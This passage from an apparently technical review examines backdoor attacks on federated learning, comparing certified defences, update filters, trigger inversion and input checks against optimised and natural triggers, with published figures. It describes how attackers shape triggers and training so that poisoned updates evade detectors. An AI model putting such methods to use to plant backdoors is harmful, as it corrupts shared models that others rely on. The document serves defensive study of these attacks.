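$$\mathrm{RAD} = \frac{\sigma}{R\,L\,s}\,\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}{2}}$$

Here $p_A$ is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that vote for the winning label, and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the share that vote for the runner-up. $s$ measures each attacker's strength, and grows with the attacker's weight in the average, the scaling factor, the amount of local training and the share of poisoned examples. $L$ bounds how strongly a change in the data can affect training, and is $\sqrt{2 + 2\rho + \rho^2}$ for the models in the paper. The formula omits a factor for the honest rounds after the attack, which is almost exactly 1 with the paper's settings.

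More noise and a tighter bound on the model enlarge the radius, while more attackers shrink it. The next table applies the formula to the paper's default settings, for an input with $p_A = 0.7$ and $p_B = 0.1$:

| Attackers | Radius on MNIST (20 clients) | Radius on EMNIST (50 clients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white has a norm of 1. Against one attacker on MNIST, the certificate covers a trigger of a single white pixel. It does not cover the distributed attack's usual 16-pixel trigger, which has a norm of 4. Even with a near-unanimous vote, the radius could not exceed about 2. Against four attackers, the certificate would cover a 16-pixel trigger only if it changed each pixel by no more than about 20 levels out of 255. These figures also assume that MNIST attackers scale their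 updates by ten. Scaling by 100 would make the radius a tenth as large.

The certificate thus covers the faint triggers, which are already the hardest to plant. Xie, Chen and colleagues tested a trigger of norm 0.1, which by the linear calculation needs a weight change 40 times as large as a trigger of 16 white pixels does. The certificate could still be useful alongside inspection of the inputs, since it rules out some triggers that are too faint to see, and inspection could catch the more visible ones.

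The proof has other limits. It assumes a convex loss function, which neural networks don't have, and the experiments used only logistic regression. It also assumes that each attacker strikes only once, all in the same round. Xie, Chen and colleagues explain how one might extend the analysis to repeated attacks, which ordinary clipping handles worst, but they did not test this.

### Attempts to enlarge the certified region

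The simplest way to enlarge CRFL's certified radius is to add noise. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested this against an attack with an optimised trigger. CRFL stopped the attack once the noise was strong enough for the radius to cover the trigger's norm in every round, but the model lost a large amount of accuracy.

*A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports a larger radius without that loss. With three attackers among 20 clients, its method has a radius of 4.54 and an accuracy of 76.8%, compared with 0.15 and 71.6% for CRFL. Much of the gain probably comes from identifying the attackers, since the method found all three in this test. The radii are hard to interpret, however, because the paper lists one of −0.275 for CRFL with four attackers among ten clients, and a distance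 can't be negative. They may be on a logarithmic scale, in which case they aren't directly comparable with a trigger's norm.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies robustness against combined changes to the training data and the test input, which matches how a backdoor works. One version clips each example's influence and adds noise during training, then adds more noise at test time. The experiments cover MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper addresses machine learning in general, so a federated version would also have to allow for clients that manipulate their updates directly.

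*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) combines a clipping bound with a check on the direction of updates. It proves a limit on the harm malicious updates can do to the average, and argues that this limit is comparable to those for Krum and the geometric median. The limits for those two methods grow rapidly as the share of malicious clients approaches half. They don't depend on the trigger, so a defender can't use them, as they could CRFL's certificate, to determine which triggers are too weak to work.

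## Which triggers does anomaly detection catch?

Update filters catch malicious clients whose updates stand out. Whether an update stands out depends at least as much on how the attackers train as on their trigger. Methods that search a finished model for a hidden trigger depend more directly on the trigger, because they look for a small pattern. Few studies have tested either kind of detector with triggers of different sizes, and even fewer with triggers of different magnitudes.

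### Four ways to compare updates

Multi-Krum looks for updates that lie far from the others. It builds on a simpler rule, Krum, which *FLTrust* (2020) sets out. For each of the $n$ updates, the server:

1. measures the straight-line distance to every other update;
2. keeps the $n - f - 2$ shortest distances, where $f$ is the largest number of malicious clients it expects;
3. squares these distances and adds them up to get the update's score.

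Krum uses only the update with the lowest score, while Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring ones. Suppose five updates lie on a line at 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 4.0, and the server is configured for one malicious client. The first four updates score between 0.05 and 0.13, and the last scores 13.54. But if several attackers send similar updates, each of those updates has close neighbours and so a lower score.

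Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, measure angles instead of distances. In each round, their server:

1. computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates;
2. looks for a cluster that contains more than half of the clients and rejects every update outside it;
3. clips the remaining updates to the median length of all the updates it received;
4. averages them and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to that median.

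The clustering is meant to remove the most harmful updates, so that a little noise is enough to neutralize the rest. It isn't expected to reject every malicious update, since an attacker can always make them more similar to the honest ones. The proof that enough noise removes a backdoor covers only linear models.

FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes itself, from a small clean data set of perhaps 100 examples. In each round, the server:

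1. trains the global model on its own examples to get a trusted update;
2. gives each client a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between the client's update and the trusted one, or zero if the cosine is negative;
3. rescales every client's update to the length of the trusted one;
4. averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

Suppose four clients' updates have cosines of 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2. FLTrust gives them 50%, 42%, 8% and 0% of the weight. If the third client is malicious, its update is still included, but with only a third of the weight it would have in a plain average.

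FoolsGold assumes that malicious updates resemble one another more than honest ones do. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, summarise the method:

1. The server computes the cosine similarity between the last layers of every pair of updates.
2. It finds each client's highest similarity with any other client.
3. It gives clients with a higher value less weight in the average.

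Lian and colleagues note that FoolsGold relies on each client's history of updates, so the server must recognise clients when they return. A lone attacker may go unnoticed because it has no accomplice whose updates resemble its own.

### How a faint trigger could lower a trust score

The linear calculation suggests that FLTrust should penalise faint triggers. In the earlier example, triggers of norm 2, 1 and 0.5 needed weight changes of 3, 6 and 12. A lone attacker among ten clients multiplied these by ten, and ordinary training added a change of length 50 at right angles. Suppose that the trusted update and all nine honest ones have length 50 and point exactly along the ordinary change. After one round:

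| Trigger norm | Length of malicious update | Trust score | Rise in the target's score, plain average | Rise with FLTrust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 58 | 0.86 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 78 | 0.64 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 130 | 0.38 | 6 | 0.9 |

The attacker needs a rise of 6. All three triggers achieve this when there is no defence, but under FLTrust the faintest produces a rise of less than 1. An attacker could make up some of the difference by taking part repeatedly. Real honest updates also would not all point in the same direction.

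### Admitted updates and attack success

Lian and colleagues measured both the acceptance rate and the attack success rate (ASR) for three of these filters. On CIFAR-10, four attackers among 100 clients put all 24 trigger pixels in each poisoned image, or 12 (two of the four pieces), or 6 (one piece). The test always used the whole trigger. Without a defence, the ASR was between 86% and 88% in all three cases. Each cell below gives the share of malicious updates the filter admitted, then the ASR:

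| Trigger pixels per poisoned image | Multi-Krum | FLAME | FLTrust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 5.2%, 9.4% | 21.8%, 27.7% | 63.5%, 20.6% |
| 12 | 3.4%, 3.5% | 17.3%, 17.8% | 64.0%, 9.6% |
| 6 | 3.6%, 3.0% | 16.6%, 8.8% | 58.2%, 6.6% |

FLTrust admitted nearly three times as many complete-trigger updates as FLAME did, yet the attack succeeded less often against FLTrust. FLAME gives every admitted update equal weight, whereas FLTrust can admit an update with a weight close to zero. Acceptance rates are therefore of little use for judging a defence that weights updates unequally unless the weights are reported too.

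The number of trigger pixels affected the attack success rate (ASR) more than the acceptance rate. FLTrust admitted about 64% of malicious updates with either 24 or 12 trigger pixels per image, but the ASR was half as high with 12. These results come closest to testing update filters at different trigger sizes, but size may not be the only difference, because attackers who hold different pieces of the trigger may also send less similar updates.

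Multi-Krum and FLAME admitted slightly fewer updates when each image contained fewer trigger pixels, as the linear calculation predicts. But FLAME did the opposite on MNIST, where it admitted 19.6% of updates with the complete trigger and 23.1% of those with one piece. All three filters kept the attack success rate below 3% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

### The same trigger with different training

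In their main image experiments, Xu, Zhang and Hu always used the same plus-shaped trigger, so the results show how much detection can vary when the complete trigger stays the same. Four of 20 clients were malicious and poisoned half of their data. In ordinary poisoning, all four used the complete trigger. In the distributed attack, each used one piece. With Neurotoxin, they restricted their changes to weights that had changed little in the previous global update. On non-IID CIFAR-10, the ASR was:

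| Defence | Ordinary poisoning | Split trigger | Neurotoxin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.3% | 71.6% | 76.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 95.6% | 53.8% | 1.2% |
| FoolsGold | 83.3% | 63.6% | 1.5% |
| AlignIns | 1.7% | 1.1% | 2.1% |

Xu, Zhang and Hu explain that Neurotoxin concentrates all the attackers' changes in the same weights, so their updates are similar and FoolsGold can detect them easily. Multi-Krum also stopped Neurotoxin here, but with IID data the attack success rate was 89.2%. Neither the size nor the brightness of the trigger predicts these results.

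Multi-Krum appears to have helped the ordinary attack, perhaps because the malicious updates were closer together than the honest ones, as Chen, Xu and colleagues found with language models.

### AlignIns and its strict threshold

AlignIns, the defence that Xu, Zhang and Hu propose, checks direction in two ways. In each round, the server:

1. measures the cosine between each update and the weights of the current global model;
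2. finds the majority sign for every weight, which shows whether most clients want to raise or lower it;
3. takes the largest 30% of the changes in each update and counts how many agree with the majority;
4. rejects an update if either measure is more than one standard deviation from the median;
5. clips the remaining updates to their median length.

Anomaly detection can flag an update whose signs match the majority too closely or not closely enough. When attackers copied the majority signs to escape detection, the perfect match exposed them.

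One standard deviation is a strict limit. If honest updates were normally distributed on each measure, about 32% would exceed it on that measure. If the two measures were also independent, about 53% of honest updates would fail at least one. Xu, Zhang and Hu don't report a false positive rate, but *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* measured rates of 52% to 65% for AlignIns in September 2026.

A limit of two standard deviations would reject only about 9% of honest updates under the same assumptions. But when Xu, Zhang and Hu loosened the limit this much, the ASR for ordinary poisoning on non-IID CIFAR-10 rose from 1.7% to 57.5%. Rejecting many honest updates reduced accuracy only slightly in their setting. Without an attack, AlignIns had 83.8% clean accuracy, compared with 85.1% for plain averaging.

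### FedMAST

*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* proposes FedMAST, which combines many signals on the theory that an attacker who hides one will disturb another. For each update, the server calculates 22 features, such as its length, its direction and how much of the change is in the last layers. It then:

1. compares these features with those of the other updates in the round;
2. checks pairs of related features for unusual combinations;
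3. compares the features with those of updates it accepted in the past;
4. rejects the update if at least two of these checks find it abnormal.

The server also tracks small, persistent changes in the structure of each client's updates and can reject a client for these changes alone. If the accepted updates look less normal than the rejected ones, the server treats the whole round as suspicious and uses a more robust average.

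The paper tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, with ten clients per round. The table shows three of them. One concentrates the backdoor in a few critical layers, and another aligns each layer of the malicious update with honest updates.

| Attack (malicious clients per round) | Defence | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates rejected | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical layers (1) | Multi-Krum | 57.0% | 50.8% | 100.0% |
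| | FedMAST | 0.0% | 15.4% | 1.0% |
| Layer alignment (3) | AlignIns | 53.8% | 65.2% | 100.0% |
| | FLAME | 50.3% | 26.2% | 94.7% |
| | FedMAST | 7.7% | 23.8% | 1.6% |
| Split trigger (4) | AlignIns | 18.9% | 54.0% | 90.2% |
| | FLAME | 15.8% | 18.1% | 89.5% |
| | FedMAST | 0.0% | 4.2% | 0.9% |

Multi-Krum accepted malicious updates more often than honest ones in the critical-layer attack, as did AlignIns in the layer-alignment attack. FLAME rejected 84% of malicious updates in the split-trigger attack, but the rest were enough for the backdoor to succeed. Every round had four malicious clients, and FLAME accepted an average of 0.63 malicious and 4.9 honest updates per round, so about 11% of the accepted updates were malicious. In Lian and colleagues' experiment, FLAME accepted a larger share of malicious updates, but the attack success rate was much lower, probably because there were only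 0.4 malicious clients per round on average.

The share of attackers may also explain why the split trigger reached 90% against AlignIns here but only about 1% in AlignIns's own tests. Attackers made up 40% of the clients here and 20% in those tests, and the robustness proof for AlignIns requires that they make up less than a third.

These tests gave FedMAST an advantage by starting it with a record of 50 attack-free rounds. It also needs to recognise returning clients. Without the record, it accepted malicious updates in the first two rounds and the attack success rate reached about 20%, but it rejected all later malicious updates. The experiments vary the attack method, the number of attackers and the skew of the data, but not the size or magnitude of the trigger.

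### Searching a finished model for a small trigger

Neural Cleanse, a trigger inversion method from 2019, examines the model instead of the updates. Zhang and colleagues use a similar search in FLIP and write the test image as

$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\delta$$

where $x$ is a clean image, $\delta$ is a pattern and $m$ is a mask that controls how much of the pattern replaces each pixel. For every class, Neural Cleanse:

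1. adjusts the mask and pattern until the model assigns images of other classes to this one;
2. keeps the mask small by adding a penalty for the sum of its values;
3. compares the final masks and flags a class whose mask is exceptionally small.

Suppose the smallest masks for nine of ten classes each cover 60 to 90 pixels, because the search must produce a pattern that resembles the class. If the attacker plants a 3 × 3 trigger for "bird", a mask of about 9 pixels is enough for that class, and its small size stands out. If the trigger covers 80 pixels and the model responds only to the whole trigger, the mask for "bird" is similar in size to the others.

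The sum of the mask depends on how strongly the trigger changes each pixel as well as how many pixels it covers, because mask values can lie between 0 and 1. Blending 5% of a new colour into all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image gives a sum of 51.2, about the same as replacing 51 pixels completely. Neural Cleanse should therefore work best against triggers that change the image little in total, which are also the ones a person is least likely to notice. It should work less well against a large, bright trigger, which a person would notice more easily. This is a prediction from the method, and a real search may miss a faint pattern or find a smaller shortcut than the attacker intended.

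The recovered trigger can also help repair the model. The defender adds it to clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on them. When Lian and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clean images, the ASR fell to between 12% and 58%, but clean accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.6 percentage points. Two other repairs, fine-tuning on clean images and pruning followed by fine-tuning, left the backdoors in place.

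Splitting the trigger made the repair much less effective when the pieces were in the four corners. After the repair, the ASR was 58.4% for the split trigger and 35.4% for the complete one, although the split trigger had started only 7.1 points higher. Both triggers have the same pixels, so the number of trigger elements would not predict the difference. Lian and colleagues do not identify the cause. A search for the smallest mask may recover mainly one corner. Retraining would then leave weak responses to the other corners, which add up when all four pieces appear. No single piece still worked after the repair, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

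### Neighbours that compare recovered triggers

ARGUS, the defence in *Your Neighbors Know* (May 2026), uses trigger inversion in decentralised networks. Each honest client:

1. searches every model it receives for a pattern that pushes images towards one class;
2. asks the sender's other neighbours for their patterns if its own works on more than half of its test images;
3. rejects the model if enough of them, usually one, found a similar pattern;
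4. permanently ignores a sender after repeated rejections.

When there is a real backdoor, different neighbours find similar patterns in their searches. False alarms produce patterns that differ between neighbours, because they depend on the data each neighbour used.

ARGUS is the only one of these recent detectors with a direct test of trigger size. Three of its eight test triggers are squares in the bottom right corner, so a comparison of these three isolates size:

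| Square | CIFAR-10, ASR | CIFAR-10, honest updates rejected | FEMNIST, ASR | FEMNIST, honest updates rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 1 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| 3 × 3 | 2.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 26.8% |
| 5 × 5 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 31.9% |

The ASR rose slightly with trigger size on CIFAR-10, but the differences are too small to interpret given the variation between runs. In the paper's main experiment, which used the same 3 × 3 trigger, the ASR averaged 1.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The size test also lacks the ASR without a defence and the detection rate for each square, so even a real increase could mean either that larger triggers attack better or that ARGUS detects them less often.

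All three square triggers are small, and ARGUS is built for small patches. Before comparing two recovered patterns, it keeps only the strongest 5% of pixels, or 51 on CIFAR-10. A faint pattern across the whole image would lose most of its pixels at this step. The paper does not test such a pattern or vary the trigger's magnitude.

The paper tests attackers who move the trigger to a new position every round, which makes the trigger harder to recover. The share of malicious updates that ARGUS caught fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. But moving the trigger also weakened the backdoor, whose attack success rate (ASR) without a defence fell from 79.0% to 49.7%. With ARGUS, the ASR of the moving trigger was 1.7%.

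### Checking inputs when the model is in use

After training, the model's operator can also check each input. FLIP refuses to classify an input when the model's confidence is below a threshold. This works because honest clients have trained the model to ignore likely triggers, so the trigger and the real content favour different classes, which lowers the model's confidence. Zhang and colleagues say that most other defences cannot add this step because they only filter updates. A backdoor that survives such a filter may still produce a confident wrong answer.

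One of the attack studies in Lian and colleagues' review tested STRIP, which blends the input with several other images and checks whether the prediction changes. A clean picture of a dog usually gets different labels when mixed with pictures of ships and frogs, but a strong trigger can force the same label each time. Blending two images equally halves the trigger's magnitude. Shokri Kalisa's experiments showed that a backdoor can fail when the test trigger is much fainter than the training trigger, so STRIP might miss a trigger that only just works at full strength.

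Input checks don't need access to updates, so they work with secure aggregation. But they can reject clean inputs that are unusual, and they leave the backdoor in the model.

### Why false alarms are common

Even an accurate detector flags many honest clients when attackers are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 clients are malicious, and a detector flags 90% of malicious clients and 10% of honest ones. On average it flags 4.5 malicious clients and 9.5 honest ones, so about two thirds of the clients it flags are honest.

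Some filters cause false alarms because they reject a fixed number of updates every round. If a server samples ten of 100 clients and four of the 100 are malicious, a round contains 0.4 malicious updates on average. A version of Multi-Krum that always discards two updates must then reject an average of at least 1.6 honest updates per round, or about one in six of them.

Anomaly detection works less well with non-IID data because honest updates differ more from one another. Suppose the distances of honest updates from the centre of the group are normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and a malicious update has a distance of 14. A threshold of 12 catches the malicious update and flags about 2% of honest ones. If more varied data raise the standard deviation to 3, the same threshold flags about 25% of honest updates. Getting back to 2% requires a threshold of 16,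 which misses the malicious update.

Trigger inversion has a similar problem. A client with mostly pictures of dogs sends a model biased towards "dog", which its neighbours may mistake for a backdoor. When clients in the ARGUS experiments relied only on their own searches, they rejected 43.5% of all updates with IID data and over 80% with strongly skewed data. Comparing patterns with neighbours reduced the rejection rate on skewed data to 14%, close to the true share of malicious updates. But on FEMNIST, ARGUS rejected 27% to 40% of honest updates across the eight triggers, although clean accuracy stayed within about one point of a defence given the attackers' identities.

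Requiring several flags before a server excludes a client helps only if false alarms are spread evenly across honest clients. In the FedMAST experiments, five clients' data sets accounted for 33.2% of all false alarms but only 6.5% of appearances by honest clients. FedMAST rejected these clients' updates 69.2% of the time, compared with 13.5% for honest clients overall.

ARGUS excludes a sender after two rejections in a row and at least one more in the next three rounds. If each round were independent, an honest client with a 10% false alarm rate would have about a 0.3% chance of meeting this condition in any given five rounds. With a 69.2% false alarm rate, the chance would be about 46%. It may be hard to tell in advance which clients are at risk. In a FedMAST test with strongly skewed data, the five clients with the most false alarms had a similar mix of classes to the other clients.

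## Can an optimised or natural trigger be both strong and hard to detect?

An optimised trigger can keep a backdoor working despite most defences that inspect updates. However, the best-documented kind of optimised trigger is visible in the input, and much of its success may come from weaknesses the model already had. Natural triggers such as sunglasses or dim light look ordinary, but researchers have tried few of the checks that might reveal them.

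### Patterns the model already responds to

In the linear example, a trigger needed a smaller weight change if it already raised the clean model's score for the target label. An attacker can search for such triggers because the server sends every client the current global model. If the model already tends to assign the target label to inputs with the trigger, it makes few errors on the poisoned examples, so training on them changes the weights little.

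Zhang, Gong and Reiter (2024), in *Concealing Backdoor Model Updates in Federated Learning by Trigger-Optimized Data Poisoning*, work this out for linear regression. A malicious client's training step is a mixture,

$$(1-\alpha)\,s_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,s_{\text{trigger}}$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ reduces the error on clean examples, $s_{\text{trigger}}$ reduces the error on triggered ones, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the triggered examples. The length of $s_{\text{trigger}}$ is at most proportional to the model's error on those examples. Suppose the two steps are at right angles and have equal weight. If they are equally long, the malicious step points 45° away from an honest one, a cosine similarity of 0.71. If a better trigger makes $s_{\text{trigger}}$ a tenth as long, the angle falls to about 6° and the similarity rises to 0.995.

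But the model also learns very little from a step that short. If the error on triggered examples reaches zero, the trigger is already an adversarial perturbation, and the attacker has no backdoor to plant. In *Poisoning with Cerberus* (2023), Lyu, Han and colleagues derived upper and lower limits on how far a backdoor moves a client's model. They concluded that a backdoor generally has to move the model to succeed, unless the clean model already gives the target label for triggered inputs. They called this exception "difficult to meet in practice", but later optimised triggers have come more than halfway to meeting it.

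### DPOT at four trigger sizes

Zhang, Gong and Reiter's attack, DPOT, fixes the number of trigger pixels and chooses their positions and colours to suit each round's global model. The malicious clients poison their data but otherwise train normally. In the main tests, about 5% of clients were malicious (two of 50 on CIFAR-10). Every client took part in every round, and the attack lasted from the first round to the last.

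The table shows the final attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 for DPOT and for a fixed pattern with the same number of pixels. FLAIR is a defence that gives an update more weight if the signs of its changes agree with the previous global update.

| Defence | Trigger | 9 pixels | 25 pixels | 49 pixels | 100 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Fixed | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
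| | DPOT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Median | Fixed | 23% | 81% | 95% | 99% |
| | DPOT | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FLAIR | Fixed | 14% | 15% | 22% | 24% |
| | DPOT | 27% | 62% | 89% | 99% |
| FLAME | Fixed | 18% | 19% | 12% | 33% |
| | DPOT | 21% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Rates of 10% to 15% probably mean that the attack failed, because the paper's definition of ASR doesn't exclude images of the target class.

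Zhang and colleagues report success against nine defences, but one of these is plain averaging. Another, Krum, reached only 47% clean accuracy without any attack, compared with 70% for plain averaging. The fixed 25-pixel trigger also exceeded 80% success in seven of the nine cases. At that size, optimising the trigger made a large difference only against FLAIR and FLAME.

Against FLAME, DPOT needed a larger trigger. Its ASR rose from 21% with 9 pixels to 100% with 49, which cover nearly 5% of a CIFAR-10 image. With 100 pixels, clean accuracy under FLAME was 67.2%, compared with 70.1% without an attack. This 2.9-point loss exceeds the two-point margin Zhang and colleagues set for a stealthy attack.

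Adding pixels to the fixed trigger helped the attack little under FLAIR and FLAME. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger fixed triggers make malicious updates differ more from honest ones, but the linear calculation predicts that the updates differ less. Zhang and colleagues report neither acceptance rates nor distances between updates, which could show which explanation is correct.

### Success without any malicious clients

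Zhang and colleagues also optimised a trigger for one round's model and tested it on the next, with no malicious clients in the system. For the 25-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, the final ASR was:

| Defence | No malicious clients | About 5% malicious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.6% | 100% |
| FoolsGold | 35.5% | 100% |
| FLAIR | 54.1% | 62.3% |
| FLAME | 28.1% | 59.8% |

Poisoning clearly strengthened the attack when there was no defence, but under FLAIR it added only 8 points to the attack success rate (ASR). The gain under FLAME looks larger in the final figures, but averaged over all rounds, the malicious clients raised the ASR only from 51.0% to 56.1%. Both defences may therefore have blocked most of the backdoor while the trigger exploited weaknesses in the clean model, which filtering updates can't remove.

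DPOT seems to move much of the risk of detection from the model update to the input. Zhang and colleagues chose trigger sizes that left the object recognisable, but say they did not aim to make the trigger imperceptible. A person could probably see dozens of altered pixels in such a small image. STRIP, which blends an input with other images, might detect the trigger because the predicted label stays the same.

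Trigger inversion might also work, since a 25-pixel trigger is small. But if an optimised trigger of that size exists for every class, even in a clean model, the attacker's target class may not stand out. The DPOT paper tests none of these checks. It also has no period of honest-only training, so it doesn't show how long a trigger tuned to one model would keep working.

### CerP and DOPA

Lyu and colleagues propose CerP, which tunes the trigger and also controls the malicious clients' training. It keeps their models close to what honest training would produce, but makes them differ from one another so that they don't look coordinated. They report that CerP evaded 13 defences on two image data sets and the loan data. Unlike DPOT, CerP wouldn't work if trusted hardware forced clients to run the official training software.

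CerP limits the $L_2$ distance between the tuned trigger and a starting pattern, so a starting pattern that is easy to see will probably stay visible after tuning. The defences that Lyu and colleagues discuss examine updates, add noise or let clients vote, so inspecting the inputs remains a separate way to catch the attack.

In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker one of 100 clients, which the server would sample about five times during the 50-round attack. They optimised the trigger to work on several simulated versions of the model, because other clients' training would keep changing the real one. With mildly skewed CIFAR-10 data, the attack success rate was above 99% under most defences, including FLAME, but 42.75% under Krum and 46.02% under FLTrust. Tightening the norm-clipping bound to a tenth lowered the success rate only from 100% to 90.64%.

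The backdoor also persisted at close to 100% for 2,000 rounds under some defences. That is surprising for one client with so few chances to take part, and suggests that the model might respond to the trigger even without poisoning. The main results don't include the comparison with an unpoisoned model needed to check this.

DOPA's trigger is an explicit pattern, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns are unlikely to appear in real inputs unless the attacker can alter those inputs. Whoever controls or inspects the inputs could therefore still stop the attack. Qin and colleagues tested only defences that work on the server during training, so they did not test this possibility.

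### Optimised triggers under common conditions

An attack's inventors choose the conditions for their own comparisons, and results for the same attack can vary widely between papers. A3FL, an earlier attack, optimises the colours of a patch in a fixed position. On CIFAR-10 with no defence, its ASR was 48.9% in Zhang and colleagues' tests with two malicious clients out of 50, but 99.2% in Qin and colleagues' tests with one out of 100. Zhang and colleagues attacked from the start of training, while Qin and colleagues attacked a model that had already learned the main task.

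Dao and colleagues tested A3FL and IBA, which uses a neural network to generate triggers, under the same conditions in their BackFed benchmark, again with 10% of clients malicious. The benchmark results don't include DPOT, CerP or DOPA, so the evidence for those attacks still comes from their inventors' tests.

The next table gives the share of malicious updates each detector caught on CIFAR-10, then the ASR. BackdoorIndicator adds its own task to the global model and uses it to test clients' updates.

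| Defence | Fixed patch | A3FL | IBA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | –, 58.2% | –, 96.9% | –, 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0%, 12.2% | 84.5%, 60.5% | 81.8%, 100% |
| FLAME | 11.5%, 84.2% | 10.3%, 99.6% | 11.1%, 100% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6%, 81.6% | 93.5%, 17.2% | 99.3%, 100% |

A3FL's patch and the fixed patch both have 25 pixels, so optimisation can make a trigger much stronger without making it larger. But optimisation didn't hide the malicious updates from Multi-Krum, which caught more than 80% of them for all three triggers. IBA reached an ASR of 100% even when BackdoorIndicator caught 99.3% of the malicious updates. Dao and colleagues found that IBA's triggers already had an ASR of up to 60% before the attackers poisoned anything. Optimised triggers may therefore succeed more because they need very few malicious updates than because they conceal them.

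Dao and colleagues write that A3FL and IBA defeat all the detectors, but in their own results BackdoorIndicator held A3FL to 17.2%. That result has limited practical value because BackdoorIndicator had a false positive rate of 99.1% in one of their tests without attackers. Multi-Krum also had an unrealistic advantage because the benchmark supplied it with the number of malicious updates in each round.

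The benchmark also exposed an error in A3FL's original code, which allowed pixel values that no real image can have. Correcting this made the attack much less effective. On FEMNIST, A3FL's ASR was 60.1%, lower than the fixed patch's 65.2%. Dao and colleagues attribute this to the small greyscale images, which leave less room for optimisation. A 16-pixel greyscale patch has only 16 values to adjust, compared with 75 for a 25-pixel colour patch.

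Optimising a trigger takes time, so a late update could give the server another sign of an attack. Qin and colleagues measured 61 seconds per round for DOPA on CIFAR-10 and 179 for A3FL. Dao and colleagues point out that IBA's attackers may have to keep training their generator until it works, which could delay their updates. But an attacker with faster hardware than the honest clients could hide the delay.

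### A pattern matched to the architecture

A trigger can also suit a type of network rather than a single model. In *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used fractal triggers, which repeat similar shapes at several scales. They argue that networks with shortcuts between layers, such as ResNet, preserve these patterns particularly well.

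On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, the full attack had an ASR of 89.2% without a defence and an anomaly detection rate of 18.5%. The table compares it with versions that lack one component:

| Version | ASR | Detection rate | Similarity to honest updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full attack with fractal trigger | 89.2% | 18.5% | 0.87 |
| Static trigger instead | 72.5% | 62.3% | 0.68 |
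| No selection of suitable clients | 68.3% | 35.7% | 0.79 |

The fractal trigger was both stronger and less detectable than the static one, so it seems to escape the trade-off. But the comparison shows the effect of the pattern alone only if both triggers changed the images to the same degree. Wang and colleagues give no false positive rate for the detector, and the full attack assumes that the attacker can choose which clients to control.

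Adding random noise to the updates weakened the attack. The ASR fell to 70.1%, 58.7% and 37.8% at noise levels of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. The paper doesn't report clean accuracy at these levels, so it is unclear whether the model would stay accurate enough to use under the strongest noise. The attack also depended on the architecture. On a vision transformer, the ASR was 76.0% even with 10% poisoning.

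An input inspector could look for unusual frequencies in the image. Wang and colleagues tested a frequency-based detector and found that it caught fractal triggers less often than conventional ones. They didn't test whether people notice the fractal triggers.

All these results need independent confirmation, because the paper's conclusion describes a different attack, based on edges and noise, with different figures.

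### Sunglasses and a cap on a stop sign

The number of elements in a natural trigger and its norm are poor measures of how noticeable it is. A pair of sunglasses can change more than a thousand pixels by large amounts, but an observer just sees a person wearing sunglasses.

*Beyond Corner Patches* (March 2026) tested sunglasses as a trigger for the label "black hair", and a small blue cap above a stop sign as a trigger for a different traffic sign. Two of the eight clients were malicious, and all eight took part in every round. The paper compares ordinary backdoor training with its own method, SABLE, which keeps malicious updates close to the global model and trains the model to separate triggered images from clean ones. FilterFL, one of the defences, is designed to identify and exclude the backdoor content of updates.

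| Task and model | Defence | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, SABLE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hair colour, ResNet-18 | None | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| | Multi-Krum | 52.1% | 84.5% |
| | FLAME | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| | FilterFL | 62.1% | 87.8% |
| Traffic signs, VGG-16 | None | 96.6% | 100% |
| | Multi-Krum | 63.4% | 98.4% |
| | FLAME | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| | FilterFL | 89.8% | 90.0% |

Both methods used the same triggers, so SABLE's advantage comes from how the attackers trained their models. The paper argues that tests with artificial patches underestimate the threat, but it didn't test a patch under the same conditions. Its results therefore don't show that natural triggers get past update filters more easily than patches.

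SABLE's gain against Multi-Krum sometimes came with a loss of clean accuracy. On the hair-colour task with ResNet-18, clean accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 87.5% when only the honest clients trained. An operator who knew what accuracy to expect might notice this eight-point drop.

An input filter that checks for foreign patterns may find little to flag in a photograph of someone wearing sunglasses, though a cap on a stop sign is more conspicuous. An evaluator could also compare the model's accuracy on people with and without sunglasses, since ordinary test data may contain both. The paper tests neither the filter nor the comparison.

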